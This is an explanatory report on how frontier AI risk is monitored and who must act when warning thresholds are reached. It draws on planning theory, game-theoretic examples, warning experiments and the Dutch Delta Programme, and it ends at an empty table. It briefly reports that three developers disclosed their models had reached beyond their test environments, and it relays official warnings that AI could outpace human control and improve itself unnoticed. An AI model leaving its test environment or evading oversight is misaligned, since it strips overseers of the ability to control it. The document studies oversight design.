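# Who monitors AI risk, and who must act when a warning threshold is reached

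## What a monitor and a trigger are, and the five tests of an arrangement

Planning by signposts is a method for decisions whose success depends on a future that nobody can forecast. Planners choose a course for now, list the developments that would make it wrong, watch for them, and agree beforehand what to do if one occurs. The method has roots in strategic planning. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), for instance, is a manual for finding the assumptions that an organisation's leaders have forgotten they were making, and for monitoring the fragile ones. Water managers adopted the method for flood defence, where a dike must last for generations and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Since about 2023, developers and governments have drawn up similar plans for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, and like all plans of this kind, they depend on somebody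 to keep watch and somebody to act.

A family with an old car could replace it now and perhaps waste the money, or drive it until it breaks down on a motorway. Instead they agree to keep it until repairs over any twelve months come to more than £1,000, then sell it and buy another with money they have set aside. The repair bill is the signpost, something measurable that they watch because a change in it would call for a change of plan. The £1,000 is the trigger, the value at which the agreed response is due. In other plans the trigger is an event, such as a flood. The family makes the decision in advance, without the pressure of a mechanic waiting for an answer. Auckland Council explains its climate planning to residents in much the same way. When floods come more often than an agreed trigger, the city takes additional or different action, before serious damage occurs.

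In AI, a model's skill at hacking can take the place of the repair bill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute found that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. A developer could treat a 40-hour task as the danger point and promise to release any model able to finish one only to vetted security teams. Task length would then be the signpost, 40 hours the trigger and restricted release the response.

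This imaginary plan is probably too late. Suppose the developer needs ten months to build the vetting scheme. If task length doubles every five months, it will quadruple in that time, so work has to start when models can do 10-hour tasks. If it doubles every eight months, work can start at about 17 hours. The level at which to start is the danger level divided by 2^(L/D), where L is the time the response takes to prepare and D is the doubling time. A faster trend therefore lowers the right trigger even if the danger level stays the same. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call L the lead time. They work backwards from the point at which present measures stop being good enough to the last moment at which a decision can still take effect in time.

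People who work on AI policy call the developer's promise an if-then commitment. A Carnegie Endowment primer defines this as a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model has a specified capability, and to delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's example, a model's coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet the storage condition should not keep the model, and would probably also have to pause development once warning signs appeared, which is another example of lead time. A company can make an if-then commitment voluntarily or a regulator can enforce one;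 the thresholds in developers' published policies began as voluntary commitments.

Haasnoot and colleagues separate signposts of the environment, which track the forces that drive change, from signposts of performance, which track whether a plan is still meeting its objectives. In the hacking case, task length is a signpost of the environment, and a count of successful AI-assisted attacks would be a signpost of performance. Environmental signposts tend to move sooner and with less noise, while performance signposts convince more people because they record harm people already care about, but by then the harm has begun. Some dangers may have no early signpost. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, drawing on Politico, relays a warning from AISI that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement may become available only once the process is under way. If no trigger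 value gives enough notice without constant false alarms, it is better to take the precaution at the outset than to wait for a signal.

Setting the trigger value is partly a political decision, because a low value brings false alarms, a high one brings missed alarms, and the two errors harm different people. Suppose that holding back a model costs its developer £10 million, and that releasing a dangerous one would do £1 billion of damage, all of which the delay would prevent. Delay is worthwhile overall if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent (£10 million divided by £1 billion). If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, its own break-even point is 10 per cent. The developer and the people who would bear the rest of the damage may therefore want different triggers even if they agree on the evidence.

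Exact values also commit the people who announce them. For *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) interviewed water officials, a nature organisation and a farmers' federation about a Dutch plan for freshwater supply. The interviewees listed the plan's critical assumptions without much trouble, but when asked for values at which to reconsider the plan, they tended to use words like "often" and "some room". The few specific numbers were either ones politicians had already agreed or ones interest groups put forward to advance their cause. Hermans and colleagues suggest that officials may prefer vague targets, which leave them room for manoeuvre.

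### The jobs that "monitoring" hides

"Monitoring" is used loosely for several jobs: observing the signpost, ruling that it has reached the trigger, deciding on the response, and paying for that response and carrying it out. In the family with the car, the same two people do all of this. In a country or an industry, the jobs usually fall to different people, and a warning can fail at any step.

The monitor is the body assigned to watch signposts and report on them. The adjudicator is the body whose finding that a trigger has been reached is final. One body can be both, but many arrangements have a monitor and no adjudicator.

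Writers on intelligence usually sort warning failures into broader categories. CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) describes a division by the scholars Bronning and Stenslie into cases where the intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat, and cases where it does but policymakers fail to act. That is a sensible place to start, but "failure to act" is too broad. It covers an official who disputes the evidence, one who has no budget and one whose staff ignore the order, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

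Observation failed in the US during the Covid-19 pandemic because no agency had the job of assembling the available data. A writer in Just Security recalls that nobody in the government was prepared to pull it all together, so Johns Hopkins University had to build the dashboard.

The Dutch freshwater plan described earlier shows a failure of ruling. A regional water authority set its trigger as the point at which supply from the lake "frequently" falls short of the region's requirements. People reading the same gauges can disagree about whether the trigger has been reached, because nobody has defined how often "frequently" is or how much water the region may legitimately claim.

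The German floods of 2021 show how a response can fail at the decision stage, as warnings were issued but did not lead to action in time. Resilience First (2022) recounts how the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, rejected the charge that federal officials had made mistakes. He said they had passed the warnings to the local authorities, who make the decisions on disaster protection.

Payment can fail simply because the family has spent the savings on a holiday by the time repairs reach £1,000. Monitoring also costs money, and Hermans and colleagues point out that everyone benefits from the findings, while the particular organisations that collect the data pay for them.

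A response that has been decided on and funded can still fail because of the people who carry it out. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company whose managers required central approval to replace equipment above a set price. The maintenance engineers, who cared more about keeping the water running than about saving money, ordered the parts separately so that each order stayed under the limit. This made replacements easier to get, but the company paid more because small orders are more expensive.

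In frontier AI, one company has often done most of these jobs itself. It trains the model, runs the tests, judges the results, decides on the release and bears the cost of any delay. Business Standard notes in *US AI accord* that developers still conduct much of their own safety testing. This arrangement has the advantage of avoiding handovers, but it leaves these jobs with the party that loses most from a positive finding. Dutch flood planning instead divides the work, with a Delta Commissioner and a separate group of experts who watch for signals.

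### The bodies, and why the question is pressing now

Five kinds of body have some part in watching frontier AI.

- Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside a British government department; its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.
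- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence, which a large group of experts from many countries writes for governments.
- Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or examine developers' safety claims, usually by agreement with the developer.

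In late 2026, warnings about AI are arriving while the arrangements for acting on them are only partly in place. On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that on the current course AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were highly uncertain, and added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety,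 including the lack of defined risk thresholds, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. In the United States, after a year in which three developers disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audit and board oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold, by 31 January 2027, the first meeting of the board committees that will review compliance.

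### Five tests

Whether an arrangement of this sort can be relied on comes down to five questions about its monitor.

1. Can it see the data without the goodwill of those it watches?
2. Can it rule that a trigger has been reached?
3. Must someone answer its finding by a date?
4. Is a response attached to the trigger?
5. Are its money and tenure safe from those it warns?

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. A monitor that detects every risk achieves little if decision-makers are not required to read its reports.

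A monitor can achieve a lot through voluntary cooperation. AISI built its reputation this way, and the parliamentary committee calls the resulting work invaluable. But the committee also observes that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. Voluntary access is least certain when a developer expects an unwelcome result, which is when an outside view matters most.

The power to make a binding decision matters when two competent parties disagree. AISI is not a regulator, and the committee warns that nothing guarantees action when AISI's assessment differs from a company's. The American accord has a related weakness. Business Standard notes that the accord's signatories share neither a government-appointed auditor nor a testing method, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about similar models, with nobody to settle which was right.

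A duty to answer a warning is weaker than a duty to obey it. The decision-maker may still refuse, but must do so by a known date and give reasons. Henry Kissinger is supposed to have told an intelligence officer, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." That may be a good reply, but it is much more useful on the record at the time of the warning than in a memoir, because others can then judge it while there is still time to act. The accord's signatories have accepted deadlines for setting up the controls, but an auditor's finding needs its own deadline for a response.

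If a warning has no response attached, people still have to argue about what to do, even when everyone believes the warning. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response* finds this problem in the prevention of armed conflict, where even robust early-warning systems are seldom connected to a planned set of actions. Burnham's reaction to the AISI letter included a new government committee and a set of principles for international talks, which are reasonable steps but do not yet amount to a safeguard on any model. The attached response can be modest. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for signals that lead only to more research, and a small step that is certain to be taken may be more useful than a severe one that everyone expects to be waived.

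The tests of money and tenure can conflict with other good advice. An auditor whom the company hires, and can decline to hire again, has a reason to be gentle, and AISI depends on the same government that it has to alarm. Distance from those in power might protect a monitor from such pressure, but it could also make the monitor less useful. Haasnoot and colleagues list "institutional connectivity" among the marks of a good signpost, meaning that it fits the way the responsible organisations make decisions, and a remote watchdog may produce warnings that fit nobody's decisions. A monitor can meet both demands if its budget and appointments are protected while its working relationships stay close. For example, it can work alongside a minister who cannot cut its funds or dismiss its head for bringing bad news.

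## Theory and experiments: why promised responses and alarms fail

An agreed response can fail even when everyone accepts the warning, because the people who promised it no longer want to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making in advance is no longer worth keeping when it falls due. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it vows not to pay for dams and levees. If people believed the vow, they would live elsewhere. But once houses are built, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and people who know this will build.

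Suppose living on the plain is worth an extra $10 million to the owners, levees cost taxpayers $15 million, and a flood would do $40 million of damage to unprotected houses. An empty plain is the best outcome, because the levees cost more than the owners gain. Once the owners have built their houses, though, the government has to choose between spending $15 million on levees and accepting $40 million of flood damage, so it builds the levees. The owners end up $10 million better off and the taxpayers $15 million worse off.

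Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers in examples like this are neither stupid nor evil, and that each decision is correct given the situation at the time. But people expected the decision and had already acted on that expectation. Deciding case by case gives the best overall result only if people's earlier choices do not depend on the policy they expect, or if those choices make no difference to society. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, society would gain most from letting everyone copy it, but a state that allowed this would soon have fewer new drugs. Hardly anyone proposes allowing such copying, so states can evidently keep some promises of this kind.

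An AI regulator could end up in the same position as the government with the levees. Suppose it promises to order any dangerous model off the market. If hospitals and banks have built their systems around a model by the time the danger is discovered, withdrawing it will disrupt them, and the regulator may settle for something milder. Firms that expect this have less reason to be careful about which models they rely on. Each concession also makes the next threat harder to believe. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses bailouts instead of levees in its flood example, where the public doubts the promise of no more bailouts because it has seen earlier ones.

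### The developer's choice at the trigger

A developer gets many of the benefits of an if-then commitment early. Regulators may hold off, and cautious customers and employees may sign up. The cost comes later, when a model reaches the trigger and the developer has to delay it. If money is all that counts, the developer keeps its promise only if

C ≤ R + pF

where C is the cost of the delay, R the loss of reputation from breaking the promise, p the probability of a penalty and F the size of that penalty.

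A developer with revenue of $26 billion a year takes in $3 billion in six weeks. If a six-week delay costs it 1 per cent of that, C is $30 million. A fixed fine of $1 million, roughly the maximum in California's law on frontier AI, is a thirtieth of C. Even if the developer were certain to pay it, harm to its reputation would have to cost another $29 million to deter it. A fine of 3 per cent of yearly turnover, close to the EU's maximum for general-purpose models, comes to $780 million. This is enough to deter even a developer that cares nothing for its reputation, if the probability of paying is at least 3.8 per cent (30 divided by 780).

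The 3.8 per cent is the same for developers of any size, because the cost of delay and the fine both grow with revenue. A fixed fine deters a developer less as its revenue grows. On these assumptions, a $1 million fine covers the cost of the delay only for a developer with annual revenue below about $870 million.

A delay may cost much more than the assumed 1 per cent, because a customer who switches to a rival during those six weeks may stay there for years. If the delay costs 10 per cent of six weeks' revenue, the 3 per cent fine deters the developer only if the chance of being fined is at least 38 per cent. If the delay costs more than 26 per cent, it costs more than the fine, and even certain punishment is not enough unless the developer also loses some reputation.

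The probability of a penalty also depends on whether someone outside the company learns of the breach, an authority rules that it was one, and the fine survives an appeal. If each step has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of a penalty is one in eight. That would be more than enough to make the company accept the $30 million delay, but far too low to make it accept one costing $300 million.

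A broken promise hurts a developer's reputation only if outsiders can tell it was broken. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple, easily understood rules partly because everyone can then see when a policymaker departs from them. A developer that writes its own promise can reduce R in advance by choosing vague words. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point to a similar temptation in government. A government loses more by abandoning a stronger commitment to an exchange-rate rule, and they consider this a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. We should therefore expect the firmest voluntary promises to come from developers that lose little by keeping them.

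In the flood plain example, the government breaks its vow because, once the houses are there, doing so is best for the country. But a developer may benefit from breaking its promise while other people bear most of the danger.

### What a rival changes

The cost of a delay also depends on what competitors do. In this example, two developers, A and B, each have a new model that has reached the trigger. A delay costs a developer $30 million. If only one delays, customers worth $100 million move to the other. A developer that alone breaks its promise to delay loses $200 million in reputation and expected penalties. If both break their promises, each loses only $60 million, because the public blames the industry and the regulator hesitates to punish everyone. The table shows A's result first, then B's, in millions of dollars.

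| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | −30, −30 | −130, −100 |
| A releases | −100, −130 | −60, −60 |

A does better to match B's choice: if B delays, A gets −30 by delaying and −100 by releasing, and if B releases, A gets −130 by delaying and −60 by releasing. With these figures, each does better to delay only if the other is more than 50% likely to delay. Both prefer joint delay to joint release, but a rumour that B is about to release could be enough to make A release too.

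This pattern arises if a developer that breaks the promise alone loses at least $130 million, the cost of the delay plus the value of the customers who would move, but loses less than that if both break it. If customers worth $200 million would move, releasing is better for each developer, whatever the other does. Both then release and lose $60 million each, when they could have lost $30 million each. In the original game, a regulator could remove the problem by making the loss at least $130 million however many developers break their promises, because delay is then better whatever the rival does. A monitor that could reliably tell each developer what the other was doing would also help, and would not need the power to punish anyone.

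### Remedies and their price

Most of the theory of how to keep such promises comes from monetary policy. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government can reduce unemployment only if prices rise faster than people expect. People come to expect the higher inflation, so the country gets it without the extra jobs.

Economists have proposed delegating monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Average inflation falls, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government can reduce this problem by keeping the right to dismiss the banker, with a penalty to itself for doing so. The banker then gives way only in an extreme crisis, when the government would otherwise accept the penalty and dismiss them. A developer could similarly leave release decisions to a committee whose members gain nothing from a launch. It would have to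 accept that the committee will sometimes hold back a safe model. It would also have to attach a large penalty to overruling the committee, or the members will learn to give the answer that management wants.

An automatic rule removes the decision. Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for instance by having Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect after two years. A two-year delay would suit AI badly. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold in that time, and a threshold chosen at the start may be useless by the end. A rule for AI might work better if it could be tightened quickly but loosened only slowly, although developers would have good reason to fear the tightening.

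An escape clause keeps the rule for ordinary cases and states when the promise may lapse. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann argues that audience costs, the penalties an institution's audience imposes when it breaks its word, can allow this flexibility without making it easy to defect. Under the inequality, a developer that would lose $100 million by using the clause will accept a $30 million delay but use the clause to avoid a $300 million one.

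That is the right outcome only if the most expensive delays are also the ones society would want to waive. For an AI developer they may well not be, because delay is most expensive when competition is fierce, and fierce competition doesn't make the model safer. A clause for cases such as an epidemic in which doctors need the model would be easier to defend, especially if someone other than the developer decides when it applies.

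An escape clause can also cause the situation it was written for. Under Europe's system of adjustable exchange rates, investors who expected a government to devalue would demand higher interest rates, which could push the government into devaluing. In theory, the result can be far worse than under a fixed rate with no escape clause. Similarly, suppose A's promise lapses if B releases a comparable model. If B expects A to use the clause, B has less reason to wait.

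### Why alarms are open to dispute

The discussion so far assumes that the model has clearly reached the trigger. In practice the alarm comes from a test, and tests can be wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or about 49 per cent, would be correct. A developer whose model is flagged could therefore truthfully say that it is probably harmless.

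It would still be wrong to ignore the alarm. In the earlier example, where a £10 million delay could prevent £1 billion of damage, delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. A flagged model is far above that threshold, and so is an untested model, at 5 per cent. A model that passes has a chance of about 0.6 per cent, so it can be released. It therefore makes sense to hold every model until it passes, rather than release it unless somebody proves it dangerous.

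A single alarm does not justify every response. If abandoning the model for good would cost £600 million, the chance of danger would have to exceed 60 per cent to justify it. A repeat test could provide enough evidence. If its errors are independent of those of the original test, it will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models again but only about 5 of the 95 harmless ones, so a double alarm is right about 94 per cent of the time. However, requiring two alarms means that 19 in 100 dangerous models are not abandoned, compared with 10 under a single test. The gain in accuracy also disappears if both tests share a flaw, such as a confusing question that harmless models fail.

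These figures support an automatic response that is cheap and easy to reverse, such as a short hold on release while somebody else repeats the test. The developer is also more likely to keep a promise to hold release briefly, because C is small. Severe measures can wait for confirmation. But the developer should not be free to rerun the test until the model passes, because a dangerous model with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

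People may also lose patience with a test after several false alarms, just as it is becoming more useful. If the share of dangerous models rises from one in twenty to one in five, 82 per cent of the test's alarms will be correct, even though its error rates haven't changed.

### Who raises the alarm when several people could

An outside evaluator who raises an alarm may lose access to the developer, and an employee who does so may lose their job. If several people have seen the same worrying result, each may hope that another will report it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models it as a game. Each of n players receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and nothing if nobody does. Acting reduces a player's own payoff by c, which is smaller than b.

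In the symmetric equilibrium, every player acts with the same probability p, and none can do better by changing it. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who waits gets b unless all the others wait too. These options must be equally good, or the players would not randomise between them, so

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

which means that (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody acts is then (1 − p)^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

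With c/b = 0.2, a player acts with a probability of 80 per cent in a group of two, 33 per cent in a group of five and 16 per cent in a group of ten. The chance that nobody acts rises from 4 to 13 to 17 per cent. Failure becomes more likely because a player is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the chance that all the others wait is 20 per cent. That chance is the same for every group size, but the player's own chance of waiting grows with the group.

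*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment that the psychologists Darley and Latané published in 1968. One member of a group of two, three or six pretended to have a seizure, and the experimenters watched whether the participant reported it. Participants were less likely to report it in larger groups. The other members were all the experimenters' assistants, so the study does not directly show how often a real group would have left the victim without help.

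In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), participants played the game for money over 20 rounds, in groups of 2 to 12. Volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit. *Application*, a later re-estimation of the data, gives fitted rates of volunteering. In the table below, the chance that nobody acts is calculated from those rates, assuming that players decide independently.

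| Group size | Each player acts: equilibrium | Each player acts: fitted | Nobody acts: equilibrium | Nobody acts: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model predicts. But Goeree and colleagues found that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which contradicts the model. They explain that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't, which pulls volunteering rates towards one half. The equilibrium rate is low in a large group, so this raises it, and even a modest rise in each person's rate makes it much more likely that somebody acts.

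Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of up to about 100 people, with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia who each made one decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In equilibrium, a group of 15 has a 48 per cent chance of having no volunteer when volunteering costs €5. Yet all 12 groups of that size, at either cost, had at least one, as did the four larger groups. In the group of 103, about a fifth of the members paid €5 each, although one volunteer would have been enough.

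The groups of three did much worse. At least one person volunteered in 67 per cent of them when volunteering cost €5, and in only 41 per cent when it cost €8. This result is probably more relevant to frontier AI, where few people outside a developer see the evidence early and speaking up may have serious consequences for them.

Some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group and asked who would give up some of it to help the member left out. They classed people who volunteered at the first possible instant as "let-me-do-it" types. When helping cost $1, these made up 22 per cent of participants if volunteers stayed anonymous and 36 per cent if the experimenters announced who had paid. At $4 the shares were 15 and 19 per cent. The estimated share who would rather no one helped than do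 it themselves rose from about 20 per cent at $1 to about 40 per cent at $4. Publicly thanking people who report a danger may therefore help, but making reporting less burdensome looks at least as important.

Even a group that acts may act late. Kopányi-Peuker cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all three. A member invested in about 84 per cent of the groups, and roughly two-thirds of those investments came at the last moment. The delay did no harm in the laboratory, but a last-moment alarm is of little use if the response takes ten months to prepare.

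Institutions could be more or less likely to speak up than students in a laboratory. A safety institute has professional staff and a mandate, and its officials may fear the blame for staying silent. But an institution often cannot speak until several people agree. If three managers must each approve a warning and each does so with a probability of 80 per cent, the institution issues the warning about half the time. Large groups did well in these experiments because many people decided separately, whereas several institutions that rely on the same test results may all stay silent for the same reason. The experiments are fairly good evidence against the claim that adding watchers makes silence more likely, but weak evidence about how often a government body or a company would speak up.

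They also concern tasks for which one volunteer is enough. Raising an alarm is often such a task, but holding back a dangerous capability may require every developer that has it to wait. If five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping their promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59 per cent.

Diekmann's game also has equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the rest never do, which is a simpler way to raise the alarm than relying on chance. Players in a laboratory cannot agree on who that should be, but a government can appoint a monitor. The monitor may still be slow, mistaken or under pressure to keep quiet, so it is sensible to name a deputy who must report if the monitor has not done so by a set date. If each would fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both would fail one time in a hundred.

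## The Dutch Delta Programme: who watches, who decides and who pays

The Netherlands has appointed people to monitor its water in this way. About 26 per cent of the country lies below sea level, and the sea or the rivers could flood about 60 per cent of it. The areas at risk account for about 70 per cent of GDP (Ligtvoet, Kunseler and Franken, 2016, *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch Delta*). In 2010 the government launched the Delta Programme to prepare the country for higher seas, heavier rain and longer droughts.

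The programme uses planning by signposts on a national scale. The Dutch do the work that makes sense under almost any forecast and save more drastic measures for later, in case they are needed. One example is the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. The first step there is a reserve 20 cm deep. If droughts get worse, water managers can deepen it to 40 or 50 cm and later send more of the Rhine's water towards the lake.

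### The Commissioner, the minister and the money

The Delta Commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, runs the programme from day to day. The ministerial decree *Besluit betreffende de instelling van de deltacommissaris* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2010) created the post, and the Delta Act (Staatsblad, 2011) gave it a basis in law. The government appoints the Commissioner by royal decree with the cabinet's agreement, and can also suspend or dismiss him by royal decree. He works directly under the infrastructure minister. His job is to get the programme drawn up and carried out, so he is more a coordinator than a regulator.

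Each year the Commissioner draws up a proposal with ministries, provinces, municipalities and regional water authorities, and adds his own recommendations. Ministers can reject his recommendations, but they must show publicly in the programme how they took account of both the proposal and his advice. The cabinet added this requirement while the Delta Act was still a bill, and expected it to make the Commissioner more independent.

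The programme is due on budget day because Article 4.10 of the Water Act, the *Waterwet* (2017), requires the minister to present it each year with the budget of the Delta Fund, which pays for part of it. In 2025, a committee of officials discussed the draft programme on 17 June and the draft reply on 19 August, so that ministers could consider both on 2 September. Parliament received the result on budget day, 16 September. After parliament has debated the programme, the minister must state his conclusions from the debate in writing, and these become part of the programme.

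The Commissioner cannot move money within the fund, change the national strategy or order anyone to raise a dike. The minister and parliament make these decisions, and regional authorities decide much of the local work. When Commissioner Verdaas became worried about how the country would organise and finance the work ahead, he could not start a governmental review himself, so he asked the cabinet for one in his recommendations with the Delta Programme for 2026.

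In a debate in the lower house of parliament, a member complained that the fund already held too little to carry out the programme up to 2039 (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The Commissioner had made a similar complaint in the Delta Programme for 2025, mainly because more dikes need strengthening than planners had thought. Other authorities also contribute, and Dutch spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing comes to just over €11 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of GDP.

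A fund with a long horizon can still shrink in real terms. In 2026 the government said the fund's yearly cash no longer matched its planned work, partly because an inflation adjustment had been withheld. It brought forward about €225 million from 2027 to help close the gap. If building costs rise by 3 per cent a year and a fund stays the same size, it will buy about a quarter less after ten years.

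Every six years the programme also reviews its main decisions and strategies. The first review ran from 2018 to 2020. The second began in mid-2023 and provides the basis for the Delta Programme 2027, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions* by HHNK, a regional water authority. Verdaas gave the Delta Programme 2027 to the minister on 7 September 2026, eight days before budget day. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he said the country must spend at least 2 per cent of GDP on water and that technology alone would not be enough. In the most vulnerable areas, land use will have to change, and farmers may have to grow different crops.

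### The Signal Group

The Commissioner's Office asked Ligtvoet and colleagues to design a system for monitoring the programme. Their proposals included a separate group to look for important changes in the outside world. The programme set up this group, called the Signal Group, in 2017.

The group currently has 15 members, according to the Delta Programme, plus an observer from the infrastructure ministry. Most members come from public research bodies, including the national weather institute, the environmental assessment agency, the statistics office and Deltares, a water research institute. The chair, Arthur Petersen, works at University College London, and the secretary is on the Commissioner's staff. After an external evaluation, the group added members from the public health institute and the national social research office, because changes in how people live can disrupt a water plan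 as much as changes in the weather.

The group uses eight indicators, according to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*. They probably correspond to the eight headings Haasnoot and colleagues use for the programme's signposts: sea level, the flow of the Rhine and the Meuse, land use and population, drought, salt in fresh water, flooding from rain, heat, and new knowledge and technology. The group collects few of the figures itself. For example, the weather institute supplies those on rain and heat, and the programme's coastal section tracks how much sand is needed to maintain the beaches.

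The group generally advises the Commissioner in the autumn, and the yearly programme includes its findings. The Delta Programme lists advisory reports for 2018 to 2022 and for 2024, but none for 2023. The Commissioner decides how to respond. The 2021 report covered that summer's floods in Limburg, among other things. The Delta Programme announced that the Commissioner would reply to it the following spring.

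### Choosing a signpost: the case of sea level

Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by five criteria: measurability, timeliness, reliability, convincibility (whether decision-makers will believe it) and institutional connectivity. Sea level is easy to measure, but the planners want to know whether its rise is accelerating. That is hard to detect off the Dutch coast, where wind and tides make the level vary considerably from year to year. The global average varies less, so the Signal Group also watches it, hoping to detect acceleration earlier.

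To find out how early a signal might come, the researchers used many artificial records, some for the present climate and some for a world that warms by 4°C by 2100. At each point in time they compared the two sets, and counted a signal when a difference that large would arise by chance no more than 5 per cent of the time. They expected a sea-level signal, on average, between 2018, when the paper appeared, and 2035. The summer rain deficit would give a signal between about 2025 and 2035 in half of the records, and average summer river flow between about 2035 and 2045.

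A signal in 2035 is early enough for adding sand to the beaches, which can be done quickly. But large flood defences take perhaps 20 to 30 years, so a decision in 2035 might not protect anyone until the 2060s. Waiting for a signal before deciding to build them may therefore be too risky.

Planners can get earlier warnings by accepting less certainty. The paper suggests calling a signal strong if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, moderate at 5 to 15 per cent and weak at up to 25 per cent. Accepting weaker signals produces more false alarms, especially when a group watches several signposts at once. If it tests eight unrelated signposts and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent with a 5 per cent limit and 90 per cent with a 25 per cent limit. A weak signal is therefore enough to justify a study, but seldom enough to justify a new storm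 barrier.

A small change in the global average is unlikely to convince a town council. A closure of the Maeslant barrier, which shuts off the waterway to Rotterdam in a severe storm, would convince far more people, but closures are rare. The programme's planners therefore also look at alarms for a possible closure, which are more frequent and so should show a trend sooner.

The signposts that do best on institutional connectivity are tied to a decision that somebody already has to make. One example is the number of winter days on which water cannot drain from the IJsselmeer into the sea by gravity. The lake's managers can use this number to decide when to add pumps to the Afsluitdijk, the dam between the lake and the sea. No single measure of sea level does well on every criterion, so the programme uses several.

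This is an account by insiders. Two of its three authors now sit on the Signal Group, and the third worked on the Commissioner's staff. They wrote it before the programme had applied the full system, so it is better evidence of how the Dutch intended the monitoring to work than of how well it has worked.

### What happened to the sea-level warning

In 2017 the Signal Group's first screening produced an early warning that sea-level rise might be accelerating. The faster the sea rises, the lower the sea level at which slow responses have to start. The same applies to AI models' skill at hacking: if it improves faster, slow responses have to start at a lower skill level.

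The warning first led to research. Haasnoot and colleagues report that by 2018 it had not sped up or changed the plan. In 2019 the infrastructure minister launched the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme, which took six years. Harbers, the minister during its second phase, told parliament that this phase would examine the order and timing of future decisions, and that the results would feed into the six-year review.

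The researchers asked which defences would still work if the sea rose by half a metre, one metre and so on up to five metres, regardless of when that happened. Climate scientists revise their scenarios every few years, and each revision moves the expected dates. The research did not go out of date because it did not depend on those dates.

The current minister, Vincent Karremans, reported the results to parliament on 19 June 2026 in *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). The table gives the main heights.

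| Rise in sea level | Consequence |
|---|---|
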